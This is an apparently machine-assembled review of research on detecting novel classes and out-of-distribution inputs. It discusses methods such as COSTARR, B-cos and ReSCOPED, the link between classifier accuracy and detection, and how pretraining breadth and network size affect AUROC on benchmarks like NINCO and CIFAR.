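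The prediction most relevant to broad pretraining is that training on additional classes improves novelty detection. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 classes from CIFAR-100 as known and 10 as novel. They trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80, but the detection score ignored the second network's outputs for those 80. AUROC rose from 75.7% with the first network to 88.6% with the second. Neither network had seen the novel classes, so the improvement must have come from the features. Novel objects still activated fewer features than known ones did, so the second network was still detecting a lack of familiarity, but it had a richer set of learned features for doing so.

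If detection works this way, it should be weakest for near-distribution novelty, because a new class that closely resembles a known one has most of the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it a "familiarity trap" when a network mistakes the new class for the known one with high confidence.

### Attempts to use the unfamiliar features

Two later methods try to use what is new in an input as well as what is missing. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) starts from how a classifier computes its logits. Each class has its own weights, most of them close to zero. This helps tell known classes apart, because features that matter only for aircraft have little effect on the score for a kind of fish. But if a new object looks like that fish and also activates some of the aircraft features, the near-zero weights keep this difference out of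 the score. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this the attenuation hypothesis.

COSTARR joins the embedding to a copy in which each number has been multiplied by the predicted class's weight. It compares the combined list with the average for that class, using the angle between them, and multiplies the result by a rescaled maximum logit. For one ImageNet class, the average logits were close, at 8.96 for 40 known images and 8.14 for the new images that the network most confidently mistook for that class. The COSTARR scores were much further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

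They tested COSTARR on five networks with a measure that counts a known image as a success only if the system accepts it and labels it correctly. On NINCO, a ResNet-50 scored 0.699 with COSTARR and 0.664 with the maximum softmax probability. For Hiera-H, a large vision transformer, the scores were 0.812 and 0.760. Most of this gain seems to come from comparing the whole embedding with the class average. When they left out the weighted features and the logit, the two networks still scored 0.681 and 0.809. These results are fairly good evidence that unweighted features contain something useful, but weaker evidence that a detector needs both weighted and unweighted features, especially for the stronger network.

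COSTARR can recover information that the last layer ignores only if the embedding contains it. In the dog example, the cats and dogs had nearly the same embedding, so multiplying it by a set of weights would not separate them.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, try to get around this by going back to the input. They use a B-cos network, a design in which the whole computation for a given image x reduces to a single list of weights, θ(x), that can be laid over the image. Where the weights line up with the image, the network has made use of what is there. The novelty score measures how badly they line up:

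$$s_{\text{new}}(x)=1-\cos\big(\theta(x),\,x\big)$$

A high score means the network's calculation leaves much of the input unexplained. The method adds this score to an ordinary familiarity score, the distance to the two nearest training embeddings. Over eight benchmarks, the combination averaged an AUROC of 95.3%, compared with 93.8% for the best earlier method, and on some difficult tests it missed up to 40% fewer anomalies. On a test that pairs each CIFAR-10 class with the most similar classes in CIFAR-100, it scored 91.1% against 89.4%.

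Comparing the explanation with the raw pixels works for a scratch or a stain, where the unexplained part is visible. A new bird species is harder to detect this way, because its pixels are no more unusual than those of any other bird. For near-distribution classes, Sivaprasad and Fritz therefore apply the formula near the end of the network rather than to the image, measuring how much of the late features the final encoding leaves unexplained. Those features come from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, so if that backbone had never learned to represent the difference between two similar birds, there would be nothing unexplained to measure.

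## Does a more accurate classifier reject unknown classes better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that were more accurate on known classes were generally also better at detecting unknown ones. They had tested the expectation that a highly accurate classifier might be worse at noticing other classes because it had fitted its representation so closely to the known ones. Earlier researchers had mostly treated classification and rejection as separate problems, and were content if a new way of rejecting unknown classes did not reduce accuracy on known ones. Later studies of hundreds of networks partly confirm Vaze and colleagues' finding, but they also include training methods that raise accuracy and make detection worse.

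### The original correlation

Vaze and colleagues trained a small convolutional network in three ways. The first was ordinary classifier training, with the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. The second was ARPL, which learns a "reciprocal point" for each class that represents everything unlike that class, so an image counts as familiar if it lies far from at least one of these points. The third was ARPL with generated "confusing samples" that stand in for unseen classes during training.

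They used six small benchmarks, each of which leaves some classes out of training. Handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, of which the network learns six. In two more benchmarks, the network learns four CIFAR-10 classes and is tested on 10 or 50 classes from CIFAR-100. The hardest, TinyImageNet, has 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones. They repeated the experiment on each benchmark with five different choices of known classes. The correlation between closed-set accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.

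That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point is one method on one dataset and the datasets differ widely in difficulty. Known digits are easy to classify and to tell from unknown ones, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Pooling such datasets could produce a high correlation even if accuracy made no difference within any one of them.

The ImageNet experiment avoids this problem because every network in it was trained to classify the same 1,000 classes. Across several families of network, the correlation between accuracy and rejection of unseen classes was 0.88 when those classes closely resembled the known ones and 0.63 when they didn't. A vision transformer departed from the trend, but its pretraining had included categories from the "unseen" sets. Within the ResNet family, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. The family has only a handful of standard members,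 which differ mainly in depth, so these figures are weak evidence about networks that differ in other ways.

### Raising accuracy on purpose

Vaze and colleagues then tried to improve detection by improving the classifier. On TinyImageNet, the published AUROC for an ordinary classifier with the maximum softmax probability was 57.7%, not far above chance. They trained for 600 passes through the data, varied the training images more, and used a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct label. With the same detection score, AUROC rose to 82.7%. Switching to the maximum logit raised it to 83.0%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the training.

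The best specialised methods had reached 79.3% and 78.2%. The improved baseline gained an average of 15.6 points across the six benchmarks and beat the best earlier result on four. The maximum logit mattered more on CIFAR-10, where better training raised AUROC from 67.7% to 90.1% and using the maximum logit as the score raised it to 93.6%.

Vaze and colleagues also gave the specialised methods better training. ARPL with confusing samples rose to 82.5% on TinyImageNet, and its average over all six benchmarks came within 0.03 points of the improved baseline. An older method, which trains on generated images of imaginary unknown classes, gained four points on TinyImageNet but still reached only 62.6%. Many papers on open-set recognition had not reported closed-set accuracy, so some of the progress they credited to new detection methods may have come from better classifiers.

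This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the training and saw detection improve. But they changed several things at once, and each affects a network's features and confidence as well as its accuracy.

### Grading how new a class is

The small benchmarks had another weakness. In one of them, a network trained to recognize airplanes, cars, ships and trucks must reject bees, porcupines and babies. It could do so by telling apart the two collections the images come from, without having learned anything about vehicles. Vaze and colleagues built the Semantic Shift Benchmark partly from collections of birds, cars and aircraft because all the classes in each collection vary in the same way. A network trained on 100 bird species has had a fair chance to learn what distinguishes one species from another.

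Every image in the bird collection has labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Averaging these labels over a species' images gives the frequency of each attribute, and comparing these frequencies shows how similar two species are. An unseen species is rated harder the more closely it matches a known one. The benchmark has 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard species, and the reported "hard" results combine the medium and hard groups.

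ImageNet has no such attributes, so Vaze and colleagues used the WordNet tree of concepts. For each candidate category, they added up the steps to each of the 1,000 known classes. The 1,000 categories with the smallest totals became the hard set. This measure is cruder, because a category very similar to one known class can still count as easy if it is far from the other 999.

With a ResNet-50 and the maximum logit, AUROC was 88.3% for easy unseen bird classes and 79.3% for hard ones. The corresponding figures were 90.7% and 82.3% for aircraft, and 78.7% and 72.8% for ImageNet. Many of the supposedly novel images in the hard ImageNet set contain known objects, which lowers the 72.8% figure. ARPL did slightly better on ImageNet (79.3% and 74.0%) and worse on birds (83.5% and 75.5%). The choice of unseen classes mattered far more than their number. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen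 ImageNet categories lowered AUROC by about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the drop from choosing hard ones.

Cars are the most informative case because the classifier already labelled 97.1% of known cars correctly, so its accuracy could barely improve. In the later tests of *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, the same approach reached an AUROC of 94.0% on easy unseen cars but only 82.2% on hard ones.

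### Does calibration explain it?

Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration, which means that a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. If ŷ is the predicted class, y the true class and p the classifier's confidence, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\hat{y}=y\mid \text{confidence}=p)=p\quad\text{for every }p$$

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Given unlimited data, a perfectly calibrated network would minimise the usual training objective for classifiers. Vaze and colleagues assume that networks with lower test error are closer to perfect calibration. If low confidence is a sign of a new class, more accurate networks should then be better at detecting new classes.

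However, the equation covers only inputs from the known classes. If someone altered a perfectly calibrated bird classifier to be 100% confident about every photograph of an unseen species, its calibration on known species would stay the same, but it would be useless for detecting new species. Good calibration isn't enough even without such tampering. A classifier that assigns a 1% probability to each of 100 equally common species is perfectly calibrated, but it detects novelty no better than chance because it gives every image the same score.

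Calibration guarantees that a classifier's average confidence on known images equals its accuracy. A calibrated classifier that improves from 70% to 90% accuracy must therefore become more confident about known images. This improves detection only if its confidence about novel images rises by less. The explanation has to assume this, because nothing in the training objective enforces it. The assumption is least secure for near-distribution novelty, because an unseen bird may share the features that made the classifier more confident about known birds. In an extreme case where the assumption failed, Li and colleagues' network confidently classified dogs as trucks.

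*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) allows a rough test of the calibration explanation. It compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways, and lists each one's accuracy, calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) and average AUROC. A network with ordinary training had a calibration error of 3.5 points and an AUROC of 88.9%. A network given mild adversarial training, which uses images with small distortions designed to fool the network, had a lower calibration error of 1.6 points but also a slightly lower AUROC of 87.5%. Other networks fit the explanation better, including one with a calibration error of 18.8 points and an AUROC of only 79.7%. Calibration may partly explain how well a network detects unknown classes, but it does not predict detection reliably.

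### A survey of 525 classifiers

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) ran the largest test of the correlation in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, evaluating 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. They distrusted fixed test sets because a set that is hard for one network may be easy for another. For example, ImageNet-O makes a ResNet-50 look worse than all the others because its creators chose images that fooled that network.

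They therefore built a separate test for each classifier. They started with ImageNet categories outside the known 1,000 and removed those that overlapped with a known class, such as "bear" when "brown bear" was known. For each remaining category, they measured the classifier's average confidence on 150 images and kept another 50 for testing. They sorted the categories by average confidence and took 11 groups of 1,000, from the easiest for that classifier to the hardest.

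Of the predictors tested, accuracy predicted detection best. The Spearman correlation between the two, which compares how they rank the same models, was 0.65 overall and between 0.60 and 0.73 in the nine easiest groups. In the hardest group, every classifier was close to chance, partly because this group consists by design of the categories that the classifier was most confident about. But some categories were hard for nearly every classifier. All 525 classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a known class that differs from the viceroy mainly by a black line across the hindwing.

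Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation between accuracy and detection fell to between 0.34 and 0.43. Some drop is expected, because any correlation weakens when the models differ less in accuracy. In that group, detection correlated more strongly (0.54 to 0.77) with the probability that a classifier is more confident about a known image it labels correctly than about one it gets wrong. This makes sense, because that probability measures how well confidence ranks images, and detection also depends on that ranking. A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still rank images badly.

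Galil and colleagues also found that replacing the maximum softmax probability with the maximum logit worsened detection for most of the 525 classifiers, although it helped some vision transformers greatly. The maximum logit is therefore not a safe default, even though it was the better score in Vaze and colleagues' experiments.

### Mistakes on known images

Part of the correlation may be a matter of arithmetic. The known images in a test include some that the classifier gets wrong, and a detector that relies on confidence will tend to reject those too. Let a be the closed-set accuracy. Let A_right be the AUROC when the known images are only those the classifier labels correctly, and A_wrong the AUROC when they are only those it gets wrong. Then

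$$\text{AUROC}=a\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, measured these two parts separately. They trained 396 classifiers, most of them on data in which between 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong, and applied 20 detectors to each. For the maximum softmax probability, the median A_wrong was about 50%, which means the detector usually could not tell a misclassified known image from a novel one. This median hardly depended on the classifier's accuracy.

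Suppose that A_right is 90% and A_wrong is 50%. A classifier with 60% accuracy then has an AUROC of 74%, and one with 90% accuracy has an AUROC of 86%. The AUROC is higher only because fewer known images are misclassified. Neither the correctly classified images nor the misclassified ones have become easier to tell from novel images. Consistent with this account, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that accuracy correlated most strongly with the detection performance of the maximum softmax probability, and generally less strongly with that of detectors that use earlier parts of the network.

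The arithmetic can't explain all of the 25-point gain on TinyImageNet, because at those values accuracy would have had to rise by more than 60 points, which is implausible. Krumpl and colleagues also found that A_right varied with accuracy among their ResNet-50s. In their tests, the maximum softmax probability had an A_right of 90.7% and an A_wrong of 67.7%, while the nearest-neighbour distance had 89.1% and 84.0%. A detector with a smaller gap between the two, such as the nearest-neighbour distance, has less to gain from a classifier that makes fewer mistakes.

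If a bird classifier is about to mislabel a known species, rejecting the image is the right response, but the usual benchmarks count it as a false alarm. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) scored nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks in two ways. When the goal was to reject only new classes, the maximum logit beat the maximum softmax probability by 80.5% to 79.8%. When the goal was to reject anything the classifier would get wrong, the maximum softmax probability won by 86.9% to 84.1%. The maximum logit ranked misclassified known images higher without ranking novel images any lower, so its small advantage on the standard test came from accepting more of the classifier's mistakes.

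Their study also supports Vaze and colleagues' doubts about specialised detectors. Its novel images came from the larger ImageNet collection, so that they would differ from ImageNet's known classes in content but not in style. The team removed the known classes and any broader or narrower categories, then spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and six more checking the images. On an earlier test set with photographs from another source, a recent detector called ASH-B had scored 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for the maximum softmax probability. On the new set, ASH-B scored 79.5% and the maximum softmax probability 79.8%, and no detector beat the latter by as much as one point.

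Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the newer detectors respond strongly to changes in appearance. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier was still 98% confident in that label, but one detector's familiarity score for the picture fell from above 99% of the novel images to above only 61% of them. Their new test set is limited because it excludes all organisms, to avoid inconsistencies in how WordNet classifies living things. It therefore contains no unseen birds or butterflies, which are among the clearest examples of near-distribution novelty.

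### Training that raises accuracy and harms detection

Galil and colleagues' classifiers differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues held the architecture and dataset fixed and varied the training method, then tested 21 detectors on eight sets of novel images. Among networks no more accurate than the original ResNet-50 (76.2%), the more accurate ones tended to detect novelty better, with a Spearman correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy the correlation was −0.08, and over all 56 networks it was 0.04.

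The rising part of this pattern consists mostly of adversarially trained networks. The strongest adversarial training cut accuracy to 54.6% and AUROC to about 71%. This shows that damaging a classifier badly enough also damages detection, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a good classifier improves. Above the baseline accuracy, AUROC declines so weakly on average that accuracy predicts almost nothing about it, though some training methods did much worse than the average.

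Of these methods, MixUp blends two training images and trains the network to divide its confidence between their labels, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another. Both usually improve accuracy, but Krumpl and colleagues found that they also compress the features and narrow the range of the maximum logit, so known and novel images overlap more. Detectors designed around the activations of an ordinary network degrade most, while those that use distances or feature statistics are more stable. The pairing of training method and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone.

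*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* includes similar experiments on small images. The table combines the paper's maximum-logit results with Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet averages. In each row, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second for the changed method.

| Change in training | Known and novel images | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | CIFAR-10; six other datasets | 95.5% → 95.8% | 94.4% → 86.6% |
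| MixUp | Four small benchmarks; their hidden classes | 93.5% → 93.7% | 90.3% → 90.7% |
| Outlier exposure | CIFAR-10; six other datasets | 95.5% → 94.2% | 94.4% → 98.6% |
| AugMix, which combines altered copies of one image | ImageNet; near and far novelty | 75.9% → 77.6% | 88.9% → 89.7% |
| CutMix | ImageNet; near and far novelty | 75.9% → 78.6% | 88.9% → 79.7% |

CutMix raised accuracy by nearly three points but lowered AUROC by nine. AugMix, another way of varying the training images, raised accuracy by almost two points and slightly improved detection. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy and improved detection. The two MixUp rows suggest that the kind of novelty also matters. MixUp made detection much worse when the novel images came from other datasets, but did not harm it when they came from hidden classes of similar collections. The paper's text, however, describes MixUp as harmful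 in both cases.

The paper reports a positive relation between accuracy and detection on small datasets and a negative one on large datasets. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the negative relation to a narrow choice of models built around outlier exposure, and this explanation seems right. Outlier exposure worked very well on CIFAR-10 when the example outliers closely resembled the test novelties. On the hard birds, where such examples are difficult to find, it lowered AUROC from 79.3% to 73.8% with photographs of places as the outliers and to 70.3% with a broad collection of web photographs. A few failures of this one method can produce a negative correlation even if higher accuracy does not itself harm detection.

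*ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, reports that accuracy and OOD detection both fell as the training set shrank. Near-OOD and far-OOD detection fell most sharply. Detection of synthetic images and images from very distant domains declined only after much larger cuts, perhaps because a network needs few learned features to detect images so different from its training data.

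### What the correlation can show about cause

Researchers can change a network's accuracy only through its data, architecture or training method, and these changes also affect detection. More data and longer training probably improve both by producing better features, which would create a correlation even if accuracy did not itself affect detection. Fewer mistakes on known images would strengthen that correlation through the arithmetic above. CutMix is an exception because it improves classification but changes the features and logits in a way that most detectors handle badly.

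The correlation is still useful for prediction. Someone choosing between two networks of the same family with similar training should probably prefer the more accurate one. But someone who has raised a network's accuracy with a new training method can't assume detection has improved, and has to test it with the detector the system will use.

Improving accuracy alone would also have a limited effect on AUROC. For the hard unseen cars, accuracy was 97.1% and AUROC was 82.2%. If the classifier corrected its remaining mistakes but separated correctly labelled cars from unseen ones only as well as before, AUROC could rise to at most about 85%, by the formula above. Most of the shortfall therefore involves known cars that the classifier already labels correctly. Measuring how much of that shortfall comes from the features would require comparing networks that are equally accurate on the known classes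 but have learned from different data. Such networks can differ widely in how well they detect novelty.

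## How much does broader pretraining improve detection?

Pretraining lets researchers compare networks that are equally accurate on the known classes but have learned from different data. A pretrained network first learns from a large general dataset. It is then either trained further on the known classes (fine-tuning) or kept frozen, so that it produces the same embeddings whatever the task. Near-distribution detection has improved greatly since researchers began using pretrained networks, but it is harder to establish how much of the improvement comes from broader data, because newer networks usually also differ in size, architecture and training objective.

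### Early evidence from text

In 2019, Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika showed that pretraining improved detection in networks other than transformers. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers to judge whether short film reviews were positive or negative, then checked whether the classifiers were less confident about text from five other sources, such as newsgroup posts and image captions. They measured the share of film reviews a detector would wrongly reject if its threshold caught 95% of the text from the other sources.

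Older models, which relied on word counts or fixed word vectors, did about as well as chance. To catch newsgroup posts, they would have had to reject nearly every film review too. Pretrained transformers such as BERT always beat chance, but their confidence on other kinds of text still overlapped with their confidence on reviews.

The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues note that BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, an older set of word vectors, was trained on about 840 billion. They suggest that detection may also depend on the diversity of the data and on the training task, which for BERT includes predicting missing words from their context. These tests mostly involved far novelty, since a newsgroup post about motorcycles differs from a film review in subject, length and style.

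### From 85% to 96%

Fort and colleagues tested near-distribution detection using vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection with about 21,000 categories, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Using the Mahalanobis score to detect CIFAR-10 images, they reached an AUROC of 95.5% with a standard transformer, ViT-B/16, and 96.2% with one that has a ResNet-50 as its front end. The best earlier result was about 85%, and they informally estimated their own performance on the task at 96%. Even the maximum softmax probability reached about 92%, so most of the improvement did not need a specialised detector.

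Fine-tuning mattered as well as pretraining. Fort and colleagues plotted the embeddings of two known classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one novel class, automobiles. The clusters overlapped in a small ResNet trained only on CIFAR-100. The pretrained transformer separated the classes well even before fine-tuning, but the Mahalanobis score clearly marked the automobiles as outliers only afterwards. The embedding apparently contained the relevant information before the score could use it.

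They also trained a linear classifier on the embeddings to recognise all 110 classes, giving it a few labelled images from each of the ten novel classes, and used the total probability of the 100 known classes as the detection score. AUROC rose to 98.7% with one image per novel class and to 99.5% with ten. Without fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, one image per novel class gave only 88.7%. These results are impressive for cases where the novelties are known in advance, but they are little evidence of whether a system would stop for something nobody anticipated.

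A similar approach helped with bacterial DNA. Fort and colleagues hid 15% of the letters in each sequence, trained a transformer to fill them in, and then fine-tuned it to classify ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011. The novel classes were 60 discovered after 2016. The transformer's AUROC was 77%, compared with 66% for the best earlier network. In real data, 60–80% of sequences can come from unknown classes, so a far larger share of a detector's stops would be warranted than in the earlier worked example.

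The DNA result is weaker evidence that broader pretraining helps. The transformer was pretrained on the training sequences and unlabelled validation data rather than on a broad outside collection. The validation data included 60 other novel classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, so the pretraining data covered many bacteria outside the known classes, though not the classes in the final test. The transformer also replaced a convolutional network, so the architecture may account for some of the gain.

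### Equal accuracy, unequal detection

Fort and colleagues' tables include several networks with similar accuracy on CIFAR-100, which helps to separate the effect of accuracy from other influences. Fort and colleagues describe all of these networks as pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

| Network | Labels in pretraining | Accuracy | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R101x3 | Yes | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
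| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | Yes | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B/16, fine-tuned for fewer steps | Yes | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | No | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

BiT, a large ResNet, was slightly more accurate than ViT-B/16, but its softmax AUROC was eight points lower. Accuracy can't explain that gap, and neither can the breadth of the pretraining data, because both networks learned from the same dataset. Architecture is the obvious candidate, but the networks also differ in size and training method. Attention is probably not essential for the higher AUROC, since MLP-Mixer has none and did almost as well as ViT.

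Fort and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps transformers and MLP-Mixer more than it helps BiT. Showing this would require comparing each architecture with and without pretraining, but every network in the table is pretrained. The headline rise from 85% to 96% doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining either, because the earlier method used a different architecture.

The last two rows test the effect of labels. DINO trains a network without labels, by making it produce similar outputs for different views of the same image. Fort and colleagues fine-tuned a label-trained ViT-B/16 for fewer steps than usual to match DINO's accuracy. The label-trained network still led by about four points with the Mahalanobis score and by more than seven with the softmax. Fort and colleagues attribute the difference to the labels, but the networks also differed in training objective and amount of fine-tuning.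 Labels could also inflate the result, because ImageNet-21k covers many everyday animals and vehicles, so the network may have already learned the classes that the test treats as novel.

### The same architecture with broader data

A more direct test of breadth keeps the architecture the same and adds a round of training on a larger collection. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) gives results for several such pairs, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as the known data. The table shows the miss rate (FPR95), averaged over five test sets that include near and far novelty. In each cell, the first figure is for a network trained on ImageNet-1K, and the second is for one that first trained on a broader ImageNet collection of roughly 12,000 or 21,000 categories. Some cells have a third figure, for a larger network with the broader training.

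| Network family | Mahalanobis | Maximum softmax |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 45.7% → 35.7% → 25.3% | 56.5% → 53.7% → 44.8% |
| DeiT3 | 43.3% → 37.6% → 36.6% | 55.0% → 56.7% → 58.1% |
| CLIP | 40.2% → 33.5% → 29.7% | 55.2% → 49.0% → 45.0% |
| EVA02 | 37.6% → 40.8% | 53.2% → 53.0% |

With the Mahalanobis score, broader training cut the miss rate by six to ten points in three model families but raised it by three points in EVA02. With the softmax score, the gains were smaller, and DeiT3 got slightly worse. Broader data seem to improve the embedding more reliably than they improve the classifier's confidence, which fits Li and colleagues' objection to output-based scores.

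Four families are a small sample, and the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of broader pretraining. The CLIP networks, for example, had already learned from web images and their captions, so the extra round only added to training that was already broad. Janiak and colleagues describe the overall trend as mild. They also found that accuracy was a poor guide to novelty detection, because networks whose accuracy differed by more than ten points often detected novelty about equally well.

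### Frozen networks without labels

Fort and colleagues needed labels to fine-tune the network and to find the mean embedding of each class. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) instead kept the pretrained network frozen and fitted detectors to the embeddings of unlabelled known inputs. They used two very different detectors to check that their results did not depend on one method.

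One is a simplified Mahalanobis distance. Without labels there are no class means, so it treats all the known embeddings as a single cloud and scores a new embedding by its distance from the centre.

The other detector, ReSCOPED, looks at the shape of the data around a new embedding z. It trains a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the known embeddings. From this model it estimates s(z), the direction and rate at which the logarithm of the density rises fastest at z, and combines it with a measure of how sharply the density curves there:

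$$T(z)=\frac{\lVert s(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\nabla s(z)}$$

For a standard bell curve in d dimensions, s(z) = −z and the denominator is d, so T(z) is the squared distance from the centre divided by d. Typical samples have a T near 1, the centre has a T of 0, and points much farther out than typical samples have a T well above 1. Real embeddings don't follow this curve, so ReSCOPED learns which values of T are common among the known inputs and flags inputs with uncommon values.

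Barkley and colleagues used 200 ImageNet classes as the known data and tested three sizes of DINOv3, a recent successor to DINO that is also trained without labels. The table shows AUROC on two near-distribution test sets.

| Backbone | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED | Gap between average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S | 71.4% | 61.7% | 70.0% | 61.2% | 9.3 points |
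| DINOv3-B | 79.5% | 82.9% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 3.7 points |
| DINOv3-L | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.8% | 91.0% | 0.5 points |

In Barkley and colleagues' tests on NINCO, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose from 70% with the smallest network to about 91% with the largest. Mahalanobis did better than ReSCOPED on the smallest network and worse on the middle one, but the two performed about equally on the largest. In a separate test on the older CIFAR pair, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, ReSCOPED reached 94.3% using a frozen DINOv3-L, close to the 96% that Fort and colleagues had needed labels and fine-tuning to reach.

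Barkley and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and found that as the network grew, the Mahalanobis distances of known images spread out, but those of novel images increased even faster. Larger networks therefore helped Mahalanobis detection by separating novel images from known ones, rather than by making the distribution of known data closer to Gaussian.

All three DINOv3 networks learned from the same collection of about 1.7 billion images, so the table shows the effect of a larger network, not of broader data. A larger network probably benefits more from a broad collection because it can represent more of what the collection contains. The experiment doesn't show how well DINOv3-L would do after training on a narrower collection.

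Results are less consistent across generations of DINO. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and networks of the same size, the Mahalanobis AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 89.5% for the first generation, 95.2% for DINOv2 and 92.3% for DINOv3. DINOv3 had the best average over nine pairs of datasets, but its entire lead over DINOv2 came from much better detection of house numbers (99.0% against 82.9%). DINOv2 would have been the better choice for detecting near novelty. As DINOv3 grew, its detection of house numbers fell from 99.7% to 98.3%. This drop makes little practical difference, but it shows that near and far detection can move in opposite directions.

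### Larger language models

Barkley and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models. They averaged a model's internal vectors over all the tokens in a sentence and applied the same two detectors. One of their tests, CLINC150, contains requests to a virtual assistant, and the novel inputs are requests outside the assistant's range. This is a better example of near novelty than their other test, which compares film reviews with text from other collections.

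| Model | Assistant requests, Mahalanobis | Assistant requests, ReSCOPED | Film reviews, Mahalanobis | Film reviews, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Qwen3 is a family of modern language models whose names include their size in billions of parameters. On assistant requests, the largest model reached about 90% without labels or fine-tuning, compared with 82.1% for the best fine-tuned version of BERT. On film reviews, the much older BERT still beat every Qwen3 model with the Mahalanobis detector. As with images, the stronger network helped most on the harder test, where there was more room for improvement.

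The results suggest that a chatbot system could reject a prompt or pass it to something else before generating any text, with little delay. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything, and a detector can use the internal vectors from that step. With Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED took an extra 5.4 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Its scores were unstable after the first few words and became more reliable as the model processed the rest of the prompt.

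### Does the choice of detector still matter?

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as networks grow, but their evidence covers only two detectors, both of which use the embedding directly. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for DINOv2 with a wider range of scores, using all of ImageNet-1K as the known data and four test sets, most of them far from it. Nearest-neighbour distance missed about 28% of the novel images, while the maximum softmax probability missed 48%. Both scores used the same backbone, so a strong representation doesn't make up for an unsuitable detector.

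Zhao and colleagues also compared six frozen networks of the same size. DINOv2 did best by a wide margin, and SigLIP, which is trained on images and captions, missed 54%. The researchers suggest that a caption describes a whole picture, so training on captions does little to make a network retain fine detail, whereas DINOv2's training includes reconstructing hidden parts of images. If so, the training task can matter as much as the breadth of the data, because the caption-trained networks were also trained on very broad collections.

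They report that DINOv2 missed only 8.9% of the images in ImageNet-O and NINCO, two sets meant to be difficult, but this figure needs confirmation. It would make these sets far easier than the standard ones, and it fits poorly with the AUROC of about 80% that Barkley and colleagues found on NINCO with a newer network of the same size and fewer known classes.

Fine-tuning gave mixed results. Ordinary fine-tuning of DINOv2 on ImageNet made detection worse on three of the four standard sets in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Fort and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved their transformer, but they started from a different network and used far fewer classes. Zhao and colleagues think that separating 1,000 classes at once is too hard to learn from limited data without damaging features the network already has.

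Their remedy divides the classes into groups of similar categories and gives each group its own copy of the network's last block. A small router sends each image to one copy, which learns to recognise the classes in its group and label the rest "other". Together with a modified form of MixUp, this cut the miss rate to 17%. Accuracy on the known classes barely changed, from 86.0% to 86.4%, so here too accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in detection.

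Better scores also still improve detection with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adjusts an existing score to account for the signs of the network's activations. The adjusted score outperformed the original across ten backbones, with the largest gains where activations can be negative and modest gains on ResNets, where they can't. The best score therefore depends partly on the network.

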